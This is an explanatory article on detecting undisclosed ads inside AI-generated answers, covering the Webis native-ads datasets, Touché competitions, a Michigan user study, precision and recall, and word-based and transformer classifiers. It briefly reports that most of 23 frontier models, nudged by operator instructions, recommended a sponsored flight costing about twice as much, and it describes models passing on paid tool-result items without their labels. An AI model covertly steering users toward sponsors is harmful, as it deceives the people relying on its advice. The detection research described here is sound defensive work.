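# Detecting undisclosed advertising in AI-generated text

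## Advertising inside generated answers and why ordinary ad blockers miss it

Undisclosed advertising in AI-generated text is paid promotion that a chatbot or an AI search engine places in its answers without labelling it. The promotion reads like the advice around it, so a reader may take it for the system's own recommendation. *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (Schmidt, Zelch et al., 2024) presented a first approach to finding such passages automatically. In Touché's competition *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025*, some research teams wrote hard-to-spot ads and others tried to detect them.

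The competition's sample answer responds to the search query "union bank online account". YouChat, a conversational search engine, wrote all of it except one sentence, an ad that researchers had the language model GPT-4 insert. The answer first sends the user to the bank's website and lists savings, checking and business accounts. The ad comes next, from character 235 to character 452, and claims that Union Bank Home Loans offers mortgages with "some of the most favorable rates in the market". The sentence after it goes back to the requirements for opening an account.

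Nothing in the layout identifies the ad. The ad names the bank the user asked about, in the same helpful tone as the surrounding sentences. The remaining clues are in its meaning and wording. It promotes a mortgage when the user wanted an account, and its praise is unsupported.

The older term "native advertising" means sponsored content in the style of the non-commercial content around it. A generated native ad is one that a language model writes to match the rest of an answer. An answer, or part of one, is organic if nobody inserted an ad into it. A native ad is undisclosed if it isn't labeled as an ad. With the word "Sponsored" beside it, the mortgage sentence would still be a native ad, but not an undisclosed one.

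Schmidt and colleagues explain that some web ad blockers stop the browser from loading the scripts that contact ad servers, while others let the scripts load but block the requests they send. Both methods ignore style and need an address, a request or a script that belongs only to the ad. The mortgage sentence has none of these. It arrives from the same server as the rest of the answer, so a blocker could remove it only by blocking the whole answer.

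Ad blockers miss most ads even when the ads contain links. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) collected ads from servers that AI agents call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. EasyList, a widely used advertising blocklist, matched 292 of 6,499 ad links, or 4.5%. Nearly half of the links started at the server operator's own address, and many others were ordinary shop addresses with a commission code attached. Blocking those addresses would also block the operator's or shop's normal content.

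### Three routes into an answer

The Union Bank ad was inserted into a finished answer, which is the simplest method. Schmidt and colleagues imagine that a provider might sell such insertions by letting the advertiser name the queries, the product and the qualities to praise, then having its own model write the sentence. Advertisers would need no skill in prompting, and the provider would never have to run an outsider's prompt. Insertion leaves an identifiable passage, which makes it easier to build a detector.

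In biased generation, the operator's instructions steer the model towards a sponsor while it composes the answer. The only sign of payment may be which product the model recommends, so an ad blocker may have no separate ad to remove. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) re-examines an experiment in which Wu and colleagues tested 23 frontier models this way. It reports that most of the models, after a soft nudge, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much.

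Promotional wording can also come from the web. AI search engines use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): they fetch documents for a query and write the answer from them. If the query contains a brand name, the documents may include the company's own pages, and the model sometimes reproduces their tone. Schmidt and colleagues checked 50 answers that GPT-4 had flagged as advertising although nobody had inserted an ad. In 26 of them, at least two of the three human annotators also saw advertising. Such wording can appear without anyone paying for it, so it falls outside undisclosed advertising as defined here, but payment cannot be detected from the text alone.

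The fetched material sometimes contains paid items. Pouryousef and colleagues surveyed 101,363 open endpoints and confirmed ads in the tool results of 226 MCP servers. Only 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit sponsored label. The model receives any such label as ordinary text and can drop it when it writes the answer.

### Chatbot advertising in late 2026

Chatbot advertising is now an ordinary business. Microsoft started running ads in Bing Chat, now Copilot, in 2023, according to Tang and Shin's *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026). Google brought ads to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December. OpenAI began testing ads in the US on 9 February 2026, according to its *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* ("Testing ads in ChatGPT", 2026). It announced pilots in eight more countries, from Canada to South Korea, over the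 following three months.

OpenAI says ChatGPT's ads are clearly marked as sponsored and visually separate from the organic answer, and promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported that at the end of August the ads were still separate from the replies and appeared only on the Free and Go plans. They were chosen by the topic of the current conversation unless the user opted in to more personal ones. In October, OpenAI confirmed that it was testing ads that fill the time while ChatGPT processes a prompt, according to Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*.

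Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa audited ChatGPT's ads with 91 simulated accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see them, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, also examines who sees ads on the free and low-cost tiers. Pouryousef and colleagues cite the audit as finding that the ads appeared below the response, separate from the generated text. They know of no other audit of ads in a deployed chatbot.

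That supports OpenAI's account of where the ads sit. It gives weaker support to the promise that ads don't influence answers, because a company could show labelled ads below an answer and still bias the answer itself. Search Engine Land reports that only 3.63% of ChatGPT's advertisers were also cited. If buying ads also bought a place among the sources, the overlap would probably be larger, though a citation is not the same as a favourable mention.

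None of these audits and reports documents a commercial chatbot putting unlabelled paid promotion into its prose. This is only mildly reassuring, because audits can count only the ads they recognise. That limit applies to *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026), which reports a November count of ads in Google's AI answers and in ChatGPT. Pouryousef and colleagues identified 173 ad networks aimed at AI agents and chat apps, and they write that networks already sell placements in both model answers and tool results. They measured only what the server returns, so their data don't show how often a paid item reaches a user without its label. Detector research therefore relies almost entirely on ads that researchers inserted into real answers, and its results apply primarily to those ads.

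An unlabelled ad of this kind would conflict with existing rules. Pouryousef and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires clear and conspicuous disclosure. Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires ads to be labelled as ads, with the name of the party behind them and an explanation of why the particular user is seeing them. Both sets of rules are based on the assumption that the user sees the ad next to its label.

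### Whether readers notice

There would be little need for detectors if readers could spot these ads unaided. The fullest evidence on whether they can comes from the University of Michigan experiment behind Tang and Shin's article. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that picked a product to suit the conversation and worked it into the reply. They recruited 200 people online, told them the study was about the chatbot's personality, and kept 179 after removing those who withdrew or did not complete the study properly. Each person completed three assigned tasks, such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, and a task of their own, then used the chatbot freely for three minutes. One group saw no ads, another saw unlabelled ads, and the last saw ads with a blue "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half the older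 GPT-3.5.

Across the four versions with ads, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One participant noticed Coursera and LinkedIn but assumed that the chatbot named them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others thought the advertisers' links were references. Users of GPT-4o rated the chatbot with unlabelled ads as more credible and more helpful than the one without ads.

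The label did not help much. *Ads That Talk Back*, a set of slides by Tang, Sun and colleagues on the published version of the study, reports that 51.7% of participants who had the "Sponsored" link noticed it. Only two to four people clicked on it, depending on the account of the study. Many more questioned the chatbot instead, and one complained that it had denied being paid to advertise.

Tang and Shin write that half of the people shown labelled ads did not notice advertising language, but the question behind the detailed result concerned the "Sponsored" icon. The figure therefore measures how many people overlooked a small label, and is weaker evidence of how many would recognise an ad from its wording. Participants also did not have to separate answers with ads from answers without them, which is what a detector has to do. About 35% believed they could tell when a chatbot was advertising,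 which measures their confidence rather than their skill.

The conditions of the experiment probably also made the advertising easier to notice. The chatbot advertised in every reply where the product was remotely relevant, almost eight times per conversation on average, and a commercial service that advertised less often would probably be harder to catch. Nearly all the participants had also used ChatGPT before, when it carried no ads, and some noticed the difference. One called the advertising "fairly obvious because most LLMs do not do that". That clue would become less useful if advertising in chatbot replies became common.

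According to Schmidt and colleagues, an earlier user study by Zelch and colleagues also found that people have difficulty spotting native ads in generated search results. Schmidt and colleagues doubt that a warning would be enough. In research on product placement, the effect on viewers persists even when someone tells them about the placement beforehand. An ad blocker for generated answers might therefore have to rewrite the answer without the ad, and it must find the ad before it can highlight or remove it.

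### Counting a detector's right and wrong decisions

A detector is a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, in this case "contains an ad" and "does not". The item may be a whole answer, a sentence or a single word. Most classifiers compute a score, say between 0 and 1, and flag the item if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more ads but also raises more false alarms.

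Suppose that a detector reads 1,000 answers, of which 100 contain an ad (the numbers are invented).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with an ad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Organic answers | 30 | 870 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain an ad. The detector flagged 120 answers, and 90 of them contained ads, so its precision is 90/120 = 0.75. Recall is the share of answers with ads that the detector flags. It flagged 90 of the 100 answers with ads, so its recall is 90/100 = 0.90. Accuracy, the share of all answers classified correctly, is less useful because a program that never flagged anything would classify 900 of these 1,000 answers correctly without finding any ads.

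F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / 1.65 ≈ 0.82

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A detector with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 has an F1 of only 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55.

With a higher threshold, the same detector flags 70 of the answers with ads and only 5 organic ones. Precision rises to 0.93, recall drops to 0.70, and F1 barely changes, to 0.80. The change is large for a user, however. If the blocker deletes whatever it flags, the first setting spoils 30 organic answers and the second only 5, but the second lets 30 ads through instead of 10.

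## Deciding what counts as an ad and building labelled examples

Measuring a detector's precision and recall requires knowing which answers contain an ad. This is hard to establish for undisclosed advertising because the text does not show whether anyone paid for it. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Instagram post about a blue smokey eye look that tags Inglot, Maybelline and MAC. The brands may have paid for the mention, or the poster may just like their make-up, and the post would read the same either way. The same problem arises when a chatbot praises a coffee maker. Developers therefore have to decide what a detector should look for before they collect examples.

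### Three possible targets

Inserted promotion is the easiest target to label. Researchers have a model add an ad to a finished answer, so they know where the ad is. A detector trained on such examples can show that a passage resembles ads that certain models wrote from certain prompts. It can't show that anyone paid for the passage, because nobody paid for the ads in the training examples. For instance, GPT-4 wrote a sentence about Union Bank mortgages that the bank did not buy.

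Another possible target is promotional language, regardless of who wrote it or why. Human readers have to supply the labels, and they sometimes disagree. A detector of promotional language can flag passages that read like advertising. That may be all a user wants from an ad blocker, but a regulator would still have to show that someone paid. It would also miss a paid recommendation in neutral wording.

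The target closest to the underlying worry is paid influence, meaning that the payment changed the system's answer. In the sponsored-flight experiment that *Just Ask for a Table* re-examines, the researchers knew which flight had a sponsor because they had written the sponsorship into the model's instructions. The influence may also extend beyond the sponsored product. A model can promote a sponsored book and subtly discourage the alternatives in the same reply, which is why *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) coded each book's description separately.

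*Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals in which advertisers bid to shift the probabilities from which a model draws each next word. The whole answer may then favour the highest bidder without any one sentence being identifiable as the ad. To label paid influence, researchers need evidence that a detector given only one finished answer doesn't have: the instructions, contracts or bids, or many answers produced with and without the sponsor.

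Both of the main datasets for detecting generated native ads use inserted promotion as the target, which makes their labels cheap and exact.

### The 2024 dataset, step by step

Schmidt and colleagues built the Webis Generated Native Ads 2024 dataset for their detection experiments. Webis is a network of research groups at German universities. They started with ten commercial topics, including banking, healthcare, streaming and vacations. From a search-marketing service, they took the 500 keyword queries per topic that advertisers competed for most, or all the queries if a topic had fewer than 500, for a total of 4,868.

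The researchers sent every query twice to YouChat and twice to Microsoft Copilot, 19,472 requests in all, and kept only English answers of four to twelve sentences. That left 11,303 answers, with topic counts ranging from 555 for workouts to 1,425 for gaming. They treated these answers as organic, although they could not check whether either company had a commercial reason for what its system wrote.

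Next, GPT-4 suggested products and brands for each topic, along with qualities to praise. The researchers checked, cut and added to these suggestions until they had 100 per topic. GPT-4 then picked two to five candidates that suited each query, and the researchers chose two of these by hand, trying to use as many different products as possible.

The researchers gave GPT-4 the query, the original answer, one product and its qualities, and told it to insert the product into the answer. GPT-4 could reword the qualities to fit the query. Sometimes it also changed other sentences without adding advertising to them, so the researchers discarded every output in which the insertion affected more than one sentence. They kept 6,041 answers with ads and recorded the character positions of each ad.

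With this single-sentence filter, an answer with an ad differs from its original in only one sentence, so a detector cannot succeed by relying on GPT-4's rephrasing of the rest. The drawback is that the dataset contains no ads that run over several sentences or slant the whole answer.

Schmidt and colleagues also checked whether the ads kept repeating the same words, using ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share. Pairs of ads on the same topic averaged 7.61 out of 100 and pairs on different topics averaged 2.47, so the vocabulary was fairly varied. But they had first removed product names and stop words (very common words such as "for" and "who"), so the scores missed a pattern they found separately. When the product had no natural link to the answer, GPT-4 often used a stock opening, and "for those who" appeared in 399 cases. A detector can learn to treat that phrase as a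 sign of an ad, although it is really a quirk of GPT-4's writing.

Finally, they divided the data into 70% for training, 15% for validation (choosing settings during development) and 15% for testing. All answers that advertise the same product are in the same subset, because a detector could otherwise memorise product names from the training ads and flag them in the test. The subsets also share as few queries as possible. The researchers also prepared ten alternative splits, each reserving one whole topic for testing.

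Two later papers give incorrect details of this dataset. Heineking and colleagues put the number of answers with ads at 6,401, but the original paper's counts by topic add up to 6,041, which also fits the total of 17,344 answers given by Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues (2025) in *Overview of Touché 2025*. *Overview of Touché 2025* names GPT-4o-mini as the model that inserted the ads, but the original paper identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo. A revised edition of the dataset does not explain these discrepancies, because Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2025), in *Webis Generated Native Ads 2024*, describe the version for the Touché competition as "the same data" in different files.

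### What the 2025 version changed

The successor, *Webis Generated Native Ads 2025*, is larger and more varied.

| | 2024 dataset | 2025 dataset, full collection |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 4,868 keyword queries | 9,062 natural-language queries |
| Search engines | YouChat, Copilot | Brave, Copilot, Perplexity, You.com |
| Organic answers | 11,303 | 35,416 |
| Answers with an ad | 6,041 | 16,051 |
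| Products and services | 100 per topic, from GPT-4's suggestions and manual additions | 11,613, from real sponsored search results |
| Inserting models | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and four open-weight models |
| Insertion prompts | One | Five |
| Length of the ad | One sentence | One or more sentences |

People usually ask chatbots questions rather than typing keywords, so Kiesel and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini turn the keywords into questions. "Lulus dresses" became "Are there any discounts or sales on lulus dresses right now?" The model also wrote 100 new questions for each of 16 topics, including some that suggest little intention to buy, such as "How do I make a stir-fry?" Another 160 topics came from Google Trends.

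The researchers found products by entering the keywords and trending topics into the search engine Startpage and collecting the sponsored results. Advertisers had paid to appear next to searches on these subjects, so the pairings of query and product are more realistic than those GPT-4 suggested, although the advertisers had not paid for a place in the generated answer. The five prompts specified the ad's position and form, such as a follow-up question or a call to action. Using several models and prompts makes it harder for a detector to succeed by learning one model's stock phrases.

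A sample on the page for Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026* contains one of the longer ads. The user asks for a budget-friendly cold brew coffee maker, and Brave's answer recommends three. The ad follows in three consecutive stretches. It opens with a question about whether the user would also like cold brew on the go, then praises a Cold Brew Tea Bottle by Bird & Blend Tea Co. for its capacity and colour, and ends by calling it perfect for taking tea or coffee anywhere. The label file lists the product, the advertiser and the character positions of all three stretches.

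The organic part of that answer is promotional too. It calls one coffee maker durable and says it "still delivers great coffee". Under the inserted-promotion target, a detector should flag the bottle but not the coffee maker, although a reader who saw only the two recommendations might not be able to tell which one the researchers had added.

Papers give two sizes for the 2025 dataset. The full collection has 51,467 answers, while the public release described by Heineking and colleagues has 44,727, of which 13,996 contain ads and 30,731 are organic. The difference is almost exactly the 6,748 answers (2,055 with ads and 4,693 organic) that the organisers held back to score the competing detectors, which Touché calls the "private test split". The ad counts match, but the public release and the private split together have eight more organic answers than the full collection.

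Keeping a test set private prevents teams from adjusting their detectors to it. For the 2026 competition, Touché again planned to use an unpublished set in the same format. Heineking, Zelch and colleagues (2025) released a fifth version of their public dataset, *Webis Generated Native Ads 2025*, in April 2026 and have since replaced it, so a score on "the 2025 dataset" needs a version number.

### Where readers disagree with the labels

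The relabelling test by Schmidt and colleagues is the best available check on whether the answers with inserted ads are also the ones that read like ads. Three annotators judged the 50 flagged organic answers mentioned earlier and 50 answers with ads that GPT-4 had missed. They did not know which set an answer came from, and the majority vote decided each label.

The annotators missed only three of the 50 inserted ads that GPT-4 had overlooked, so most of the "ad" labels, even on these ads, match what an attentive reader sees. But the annotators were looking for advertising, unlike the participants in the Michigan experiment, so ordinary users might still not notice these ads.

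The "organic" labels did much worse, since the majority agreed with GPT-4 on 26 of the 50 flagged answers, seven of them unanimously. Some of the flagged passages are debatable. For the query "synchrony home", the name of a credit card, GPT-4 flagged both the description of the card and a list of the bank's other products. Schmidt and colleagues note that the description relates directly to the query, whereas the list arguably goes beyond it and reads like advertising. They also consider it a matter of personal judgment whether a list of T-shirts is advertising when the user searched for T-shirts.

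The choice of target can change a detector's measured quality considerably. GPT-4's precision was 0.48 on the test set that mixed all topics, so 52% of its flags were false alarms. If the annotators' verdict on the 50 answers held for all of those false alarms, 52% of them would count as correct detections of promotional language. The same detector's precision would then be 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.52, or about 0.75.

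Schmidt and colleagues argue that such flags should count as correct for ad blocking, even though they lower the measured precision. That is reasonable for someone who wants plain information and does not care whether the sales talk came from a sponsor or a company's website. But the flags would be a poor basis for accusing a search engine of hiding paid ads, because no one is known to have paid for the flagged text.

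GPT-4 had already flagged all 50 organic answers in the test, so the result does not mean that half of all organic answers contain advertising language. With a sample of 50, the true share among flagged answers could plausibly be between 39% and 65%. The share may also differ for the 2025 answers, which come from more search engines and differently worded queries.

### Sponsorship that people wrote

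In sponsored podcasts and videos, the speaker has a real commercial relationship with an advertiser, which the inserted ads lack. Heineking and colleagues know of no public dataset of real ads written by language models, but they consider sponsored segments closely similar. The advertiser gives the creator an outline, and the creator adapts it to a particular style and audience, much as a model adapts the product details in its prompt. Heineking and colleagues cite Reddy and colleagues, who classified sentences in podcast transcripts and descriptions to find sponsored passages, and Kok-Shun and Chan, who used GPT-4o to look for them in YouTube transcripts.

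Human-made ads without proper disclosure also seem to be common. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) cites a finding that only about 10% of affiliate content on YouTube and Pinterest carried any disclosure. Affiliate links earn the creator a commission, so they are evidence of a commercial relationship whatever the wording around them. The paper also cites an estimate that, among the influencers studied, 17.7% of posts without a sponsorship declaration were sponsored.

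*ChildSafeAds Shared Task 2026* (Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition dataset that relied on viewers to find sponsorship. It contains 3,360 segments from YouTube videos likely to reach children and teenagers. The segments came from SponsorBlock, a browser extension whose users mark where a sponsorship starts and ends so that others can skip it. YouTube's own "Includes paid promotion" label was absent from 45.5% of the videos, so a search that relied on the label would have missed those videos.

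Many of these creators disclosed the sponsor in another way, such as by naming it aloud. Only 515 of the 3,360 segments, about 15%, are labelled "undisclosed advertising", which applies if none of the transcript, the description and YouTube's label contains a disclosure. This share is uncertain because GPT-5.4 assigned the labels. A second model independently labelled 504 of the videos and chose the same full set of legal flags for only 44.4% of them.

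ChildSafeAds cannot test ad detection on its own because every example is a sponsor segment. Competitors had to identify the type of offer, the product category and possible legal problems. Without non-commercial examples, the dataset cannot measure how often a detector raises false alarms. Unmarked parts of the same videos might serve as non-commercial examples, but some could contain sponsorship that no viewer noticed. Because viewers can miss sponsorship, the subtlest promotions, which a detector would be most useful for finding, are probably underrepresented among the marked segments.

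The way the data are divided also lets a system gain points by remembering advertisers. No YouTube channel appears in both the training and the test data, but some advertisers do. Bertaglia and colleagues cite one team's count that 70.4% of the test examples promote an advertiser that also appears in the labelled data. In the Webis datasets, each product appears in only one subset, which is meant to prevent this kind of shortcut.

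Gui and colleagues' Instagram data are better suited to detection because they include organic posts. The researchers collected 592 posts with legally sufficient disclosure and 551 without, all by influencers in a Dutch register. Two experts judged the 551 posts, and a third decided when they disagreed or were unsure. They classed 127 as undisclosed ads and 424 as organic. The first two experts were uncertain about 10.34% of the posts. On the rest, they agreed 92.64% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The label "undisclosed ad" is still an expert opinion, since the experts had no payment records to confirm it.

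Human-made ads like these could test whether a detector trained on GPT-4's sentences can recognize advertising in general. They contain real sales pitches, which creators often spread over many sentences. A detector that failed on them would probably have learned the writing patterns of the models that inserted the training ads.

Training a chatbot ad detector on social media posts would be riskier, because the posts contain clues that generated answers lack. In the Instagram data, 93.7% of the undisclosed ads mention another account, compared with 12.7% of the organic posts, so a program that only looked for such mentions would do quite well. Gui and colleagues removed explicit cues such as "#ad" from the disclosed posts before testing their models. Sponsored videos would need similar editing to remove the speaker's thanks to the sponsor.

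Sponsored videos also don't answer a user's question. *NaiAD* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) added 623 human sponsorship passages from YouTube to 58,376 ads written by language models. Its format required a user query for every passage, so a model invented queries for the human ones. A detector trained on these pairs would learn from real sponsorships but invented questions, so it could not learn how a paid passage departs from what the user actually asked. Learning that would require real chatbot answers and records of who had paid for what, which only the operators and their advertisers are likely to have.

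## Choosing and training a classifier

Without such records, researchers have trained detectors on inserted ads, mostly those in the two Webis datasets. The detectors differ in how much text they classify at once, from single sentences to whole answers, and in how precisely their training labels mark the ad's position.

Training is similar for most of them. The model gives each example a score ŷ between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the example is an ad. The label y is 1 for an ad and 0 for organic text. A loss function converts the gap between score and label into a penalty, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to lower the average penalty. Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *JU-NLP at Touché*, used binary cross-entropy, a common choice:

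loss = −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

If the model gives an ad a score of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. A score of 0.1 would give a loss of 2.30, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than slight hesitation about a correct answer. Developers usually train for several epochs, or passes through all the training examples, and keep the version that does best on the validation data.

### Models that ignore word order

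The detectors that need the least computation treat a text as a collection of words. Heineking and colleagues trained a random forest on single sentences, each represented as a row of ones and zeros showing which words from a vocabulary occur in it. They kept only the words whose presence best separates ads from other sentences in the training data. A random forest consists of many decision trees, which classify a sentence through a series of yes/no tests, such as whether it contains "perfect". Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the data, and the forest classifies a new sentence by majority vote of its trees.

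Ad sentences are rare compared with organic ones, so a forest could make few mistakes by never flagging anything. Heineking and colleagues gave ad sentences more weight during training to counter this. They also chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the validation data.

*Pirate Passau at Touché* (Al Bouhairi and Alhamzeh, 2025) uses a forest of 100 trees to classify whole answers. It replaces the ones and zeros with TF-IDF weights, which multiply a word's frequency in the answer by a factor that shrinks as more answers contain the word. On the 2024 data, this forest classified 87% of the answers correctly. A program that never flagged anything would get about 65% right, because that share of the answers is organic.

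A support-vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Heineking and colleagues used a linear SVM, whose boundary is flat. They represented each word by 300 numbers from Word2Vec, which gives similar numbers to words that occur in similar contexts, and averaged these over the sentence. On the 2025 reference set, the test part of the public dataset, the SVM reached an F1 of only 0.595, against 0.898 for the random forest. Averaging is a likely reason, because a single telltale word has little effect on an average over twenty words, whereas the forest's input records it as a 1 in its own column.

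The SVM's main weakness was false alarms. Its precision was 0.470, which works out to roughly 1,740 of the 4,316 organic answers in the test, or 40%. Part of the problem is the rule for combining sentences. Both the SVM and the forest flag an answer if they flag at least one sentence in it, so a long answer gives them many chances to be wrong. If a detector wrongly flags a share a of organic sentences, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag this share of organic answers with n sentences:

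1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

Suppose a detector flags an answer whenever it flags any of its sentences, and its errors are independent. With a false-positive rate of 0.05 per sentence, it would wrongly flag 40% of ten-sentence answers. With a rate of 0.005, it would wrongly flag 5%, which is about the rate at which the random forest flagged organic answers. A sentence detector therefore needs a lower false-positive rate than sentence-level evaluation alone would suggest.

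Heineking and colleagues also tried a dictionary, the closest counterpart to the filter lists of ordinary ad blockers. Their first version used words that the General Inquirer, a word list from the 1960s, marks as positive or overstated, and it did worse than random guessing. They then used the 200 words most strongly associated with ads in the training data, which worked better but still fell short of every other detector. Organic answers to shopping questions also contain a lot of praise, so a list of positive words doesn't reliably distinguish inserted praise from the rest.

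### Judging two sentences at a time

The other detectors are transformers, neural networks that represent each word using the words around it. A transformer can therefore distinguish "rich" in a description of coffee from "rich" in a description of a banker. Its developers first train it on a large amount of general text. Researchers then fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own labelled examples.

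Schmidt and colleagues fine-tuned two small transformers, MiniLM and MPNet, on pairs of adjacent sentences. They adapted next-sentence prediction, a training task in which a model predicts whether one sentence follows another in a text. Their versions predict whether two sentences would be adjacent in an answer without ads.

A positive pair, labelled as an ad, consists of the sentence with the inserted ad and the sentence just before or after it. In the Union Bank answer, the list of accounts followed by the mortgage sentence would be one such pair. The matching negative pair comes from the same place in the answer before GPT-4 changed it. Schmidt and colleagues then added negative pairs from the rest of the original answers, so that the share of pairs with ads matched the share of answers with ads.

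Training on matched versions of a response, one with an ad and one without, is efficient. Both versions come from the same search engine and answer the same query, so the model cannot identify the one with the ad by topic alone. It has to use the ad's wording or its fit with the neighbouring sentence.

On the 2024 test set that mixed all ten topics, MPNet had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97. MiniLM, which has about a fifth as many parameters, had a precision of 0.99 but a recall of 0.91, so it missed about three times as many ads.

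Sentence pairs suit the 2024 dataset particularly well because every ad in it is one sentence long. In a longer ad, such as the one for the cold brew bottle, two neighbouring sentences may both be advertising. The pair then contains no shift from ordinary text to advertising, so the classifier can rely only on promotional wording. It also has no access to the user's query or the rest of the response.

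### Judging the whole answer

A whole-answer classifier takes in the full text and returns one score. Its training labels mark whether an answer contains an ad, but not where. In *Git Gud at Touché*, Kamani, Taqi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six transformers this way on the 2024 data, each for three epochs, without giving them the query. The models included RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two successors to the language model BERT.

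| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 0.990 | 0.962 | 0.976 |
| RoBERTa, already tuned for ad detection | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.992 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.995 |

MPNet's F1 of 0.976 is almost the same as the 0.975 implied by Schmidt and colleagues' sentence-pair results. Giving MPNet the whole answer instead of sentence pairs therefore made practically no difference on this dataset, and the later gains came from other models. A RoBERTa model already fine-tuned for ad detection did slightly worse than plain RoBERTa-base, so earlier training on other ads didn't help here.

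Differences this small can also come from the training run. Al Bouhairi and Alhamzeh fine-tuned MiniLM and MPNet on whole answers from the same dataset and got the opposite ranking, with 97% accuracy for MiniLM and 88% for MPNet. Since Kamani and colleagues reached 98% with MPNet, the 88% probably reflects that run more than the model. Anyone choosing between two transformers should train each several times before trusting a difference of a few points.

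Fine-tuning matters much more. Al Bouhairi and Alhamzeh also used MiniLM without fine-tuning it. MiniLM converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers, which a random forest then classified. Accuracy was 66%, barely above what never flagging anything would achieve and far below the accuracy of the word-based forest. A general-purpose embedding mostly represents what a text is about, and one inserted sentence changes that very little.

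All these whole-answer detectors have a length limit. Kamani and colleagues cut off every answer after 512 tokens (the word pieces into which a model splits text), as did Dutta and colleagues. Their detectors therefore miss any ad that appears after that point.

### Adding the user's query

Giving the classifier the query should help in principle, because a sentence about mortgages looks more suspicious to someone who knows that the user asked about an online account. Dutta and colleagues describe a template for DeBERTa that contains the query and the answer and ends with a question about whether the response contains an advertisement. They gave MPNet only the answer. However, they write in the abstract that both detectors rely on the answer alone.

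Comparing the two detectors does not show how much the query helps, because they also differ in the underlying model, the template and the number of epochs. Scores on the 2024 data are also too high to show much improvement. Dutta and colleagues report an F1 of 0.99 for MPNet on familiar data, and DeBERTa-v3-large reached 0.995 without the query. A useful experiment would train the same model with and without the query and test both on harder ads.

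The printed template ends with the correct label, after the word "Answer". A developer who copies the template has to leave that slot empty. Otherwise the classifier can learn to read the label from its input, and its training scores will be meaningless.

Interest in the query continued in 2026, when Touché's competition supplied it with every answer and ranked whole-answer detectors by F1. The programme for Touché's meeting in Jena on 21 September 2026 lists Samuel Stalder as the presenter of *ZHAW at Touché* (ZHAW is the Zurich University of Applied Sciences), a paper on detecting ads with "Query-Aware Transformers and Neutral Reference Embeddings". A query-aware transformer takes in the query along with the answer. The neutral reference is presumably an embedding of text without advertising, which a detector could compare with the answer to measure how far it departs from plain information.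 This might help with shopping questions, where even an ad-free answer has to name and describe products.

### Labelling every word piece

Like the detectors above, a token classifier takes the whole answer as input, but it labels every token. Heineking and colleagues trained two on the 2025 data, one based on BERT and one on ModernBERT, a more recent redesign. The labels follow a scheme that researchers commonly use to find names of people and places in text. "B" marks the first token of a stretch, "I" marks any later token in it, and "O" marks a token outside any stretch. The 2025 dataset has separate "B" and "I" tags for the advertised item, the advertiser and the rest of the ad's wording, which makes seven tags including "O".

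Suppose that the cold brew answer ended with a shorter ad, "Try the Cold Brew Tea Bottle from Bird & Blend" (an invented sentence). The last organic word before it is "preferences". Ignoring punctuation and treating each word as one token, the tags would be:

| Word | Tag | Role |
|---|---|---|
| preferences | O | organic text |
| Try | B-AD | ad wording begins |
| the | I-AD | ad wording continues |
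| Cold | B-ITEM | product name begins |
| Brew | I-ITEM | product name continues |
| Tea | I-ITEM | product name continues |
| Bottle | I-ITEM | product name continues |
| from | B-AD | ad wording begins again |
| Bird | B-ADVERTISER | advertiser's name begins |
| & | I-ADVERTISER | advertiser's name continues |
| Blend | I-ADVERTISER | advertiser's name continues |

The simplest way to turn these tags into a decision is to flag the answer if any token has a tag other than O. All ten words of the ad have such tags, so the detector flags the answer. It would also flag the answer if it had tagged only "Tea Bottle". A token classifier can therefore be very good at recognising answers with ads but noticeably worse at marking exactly where the ads start and stop.

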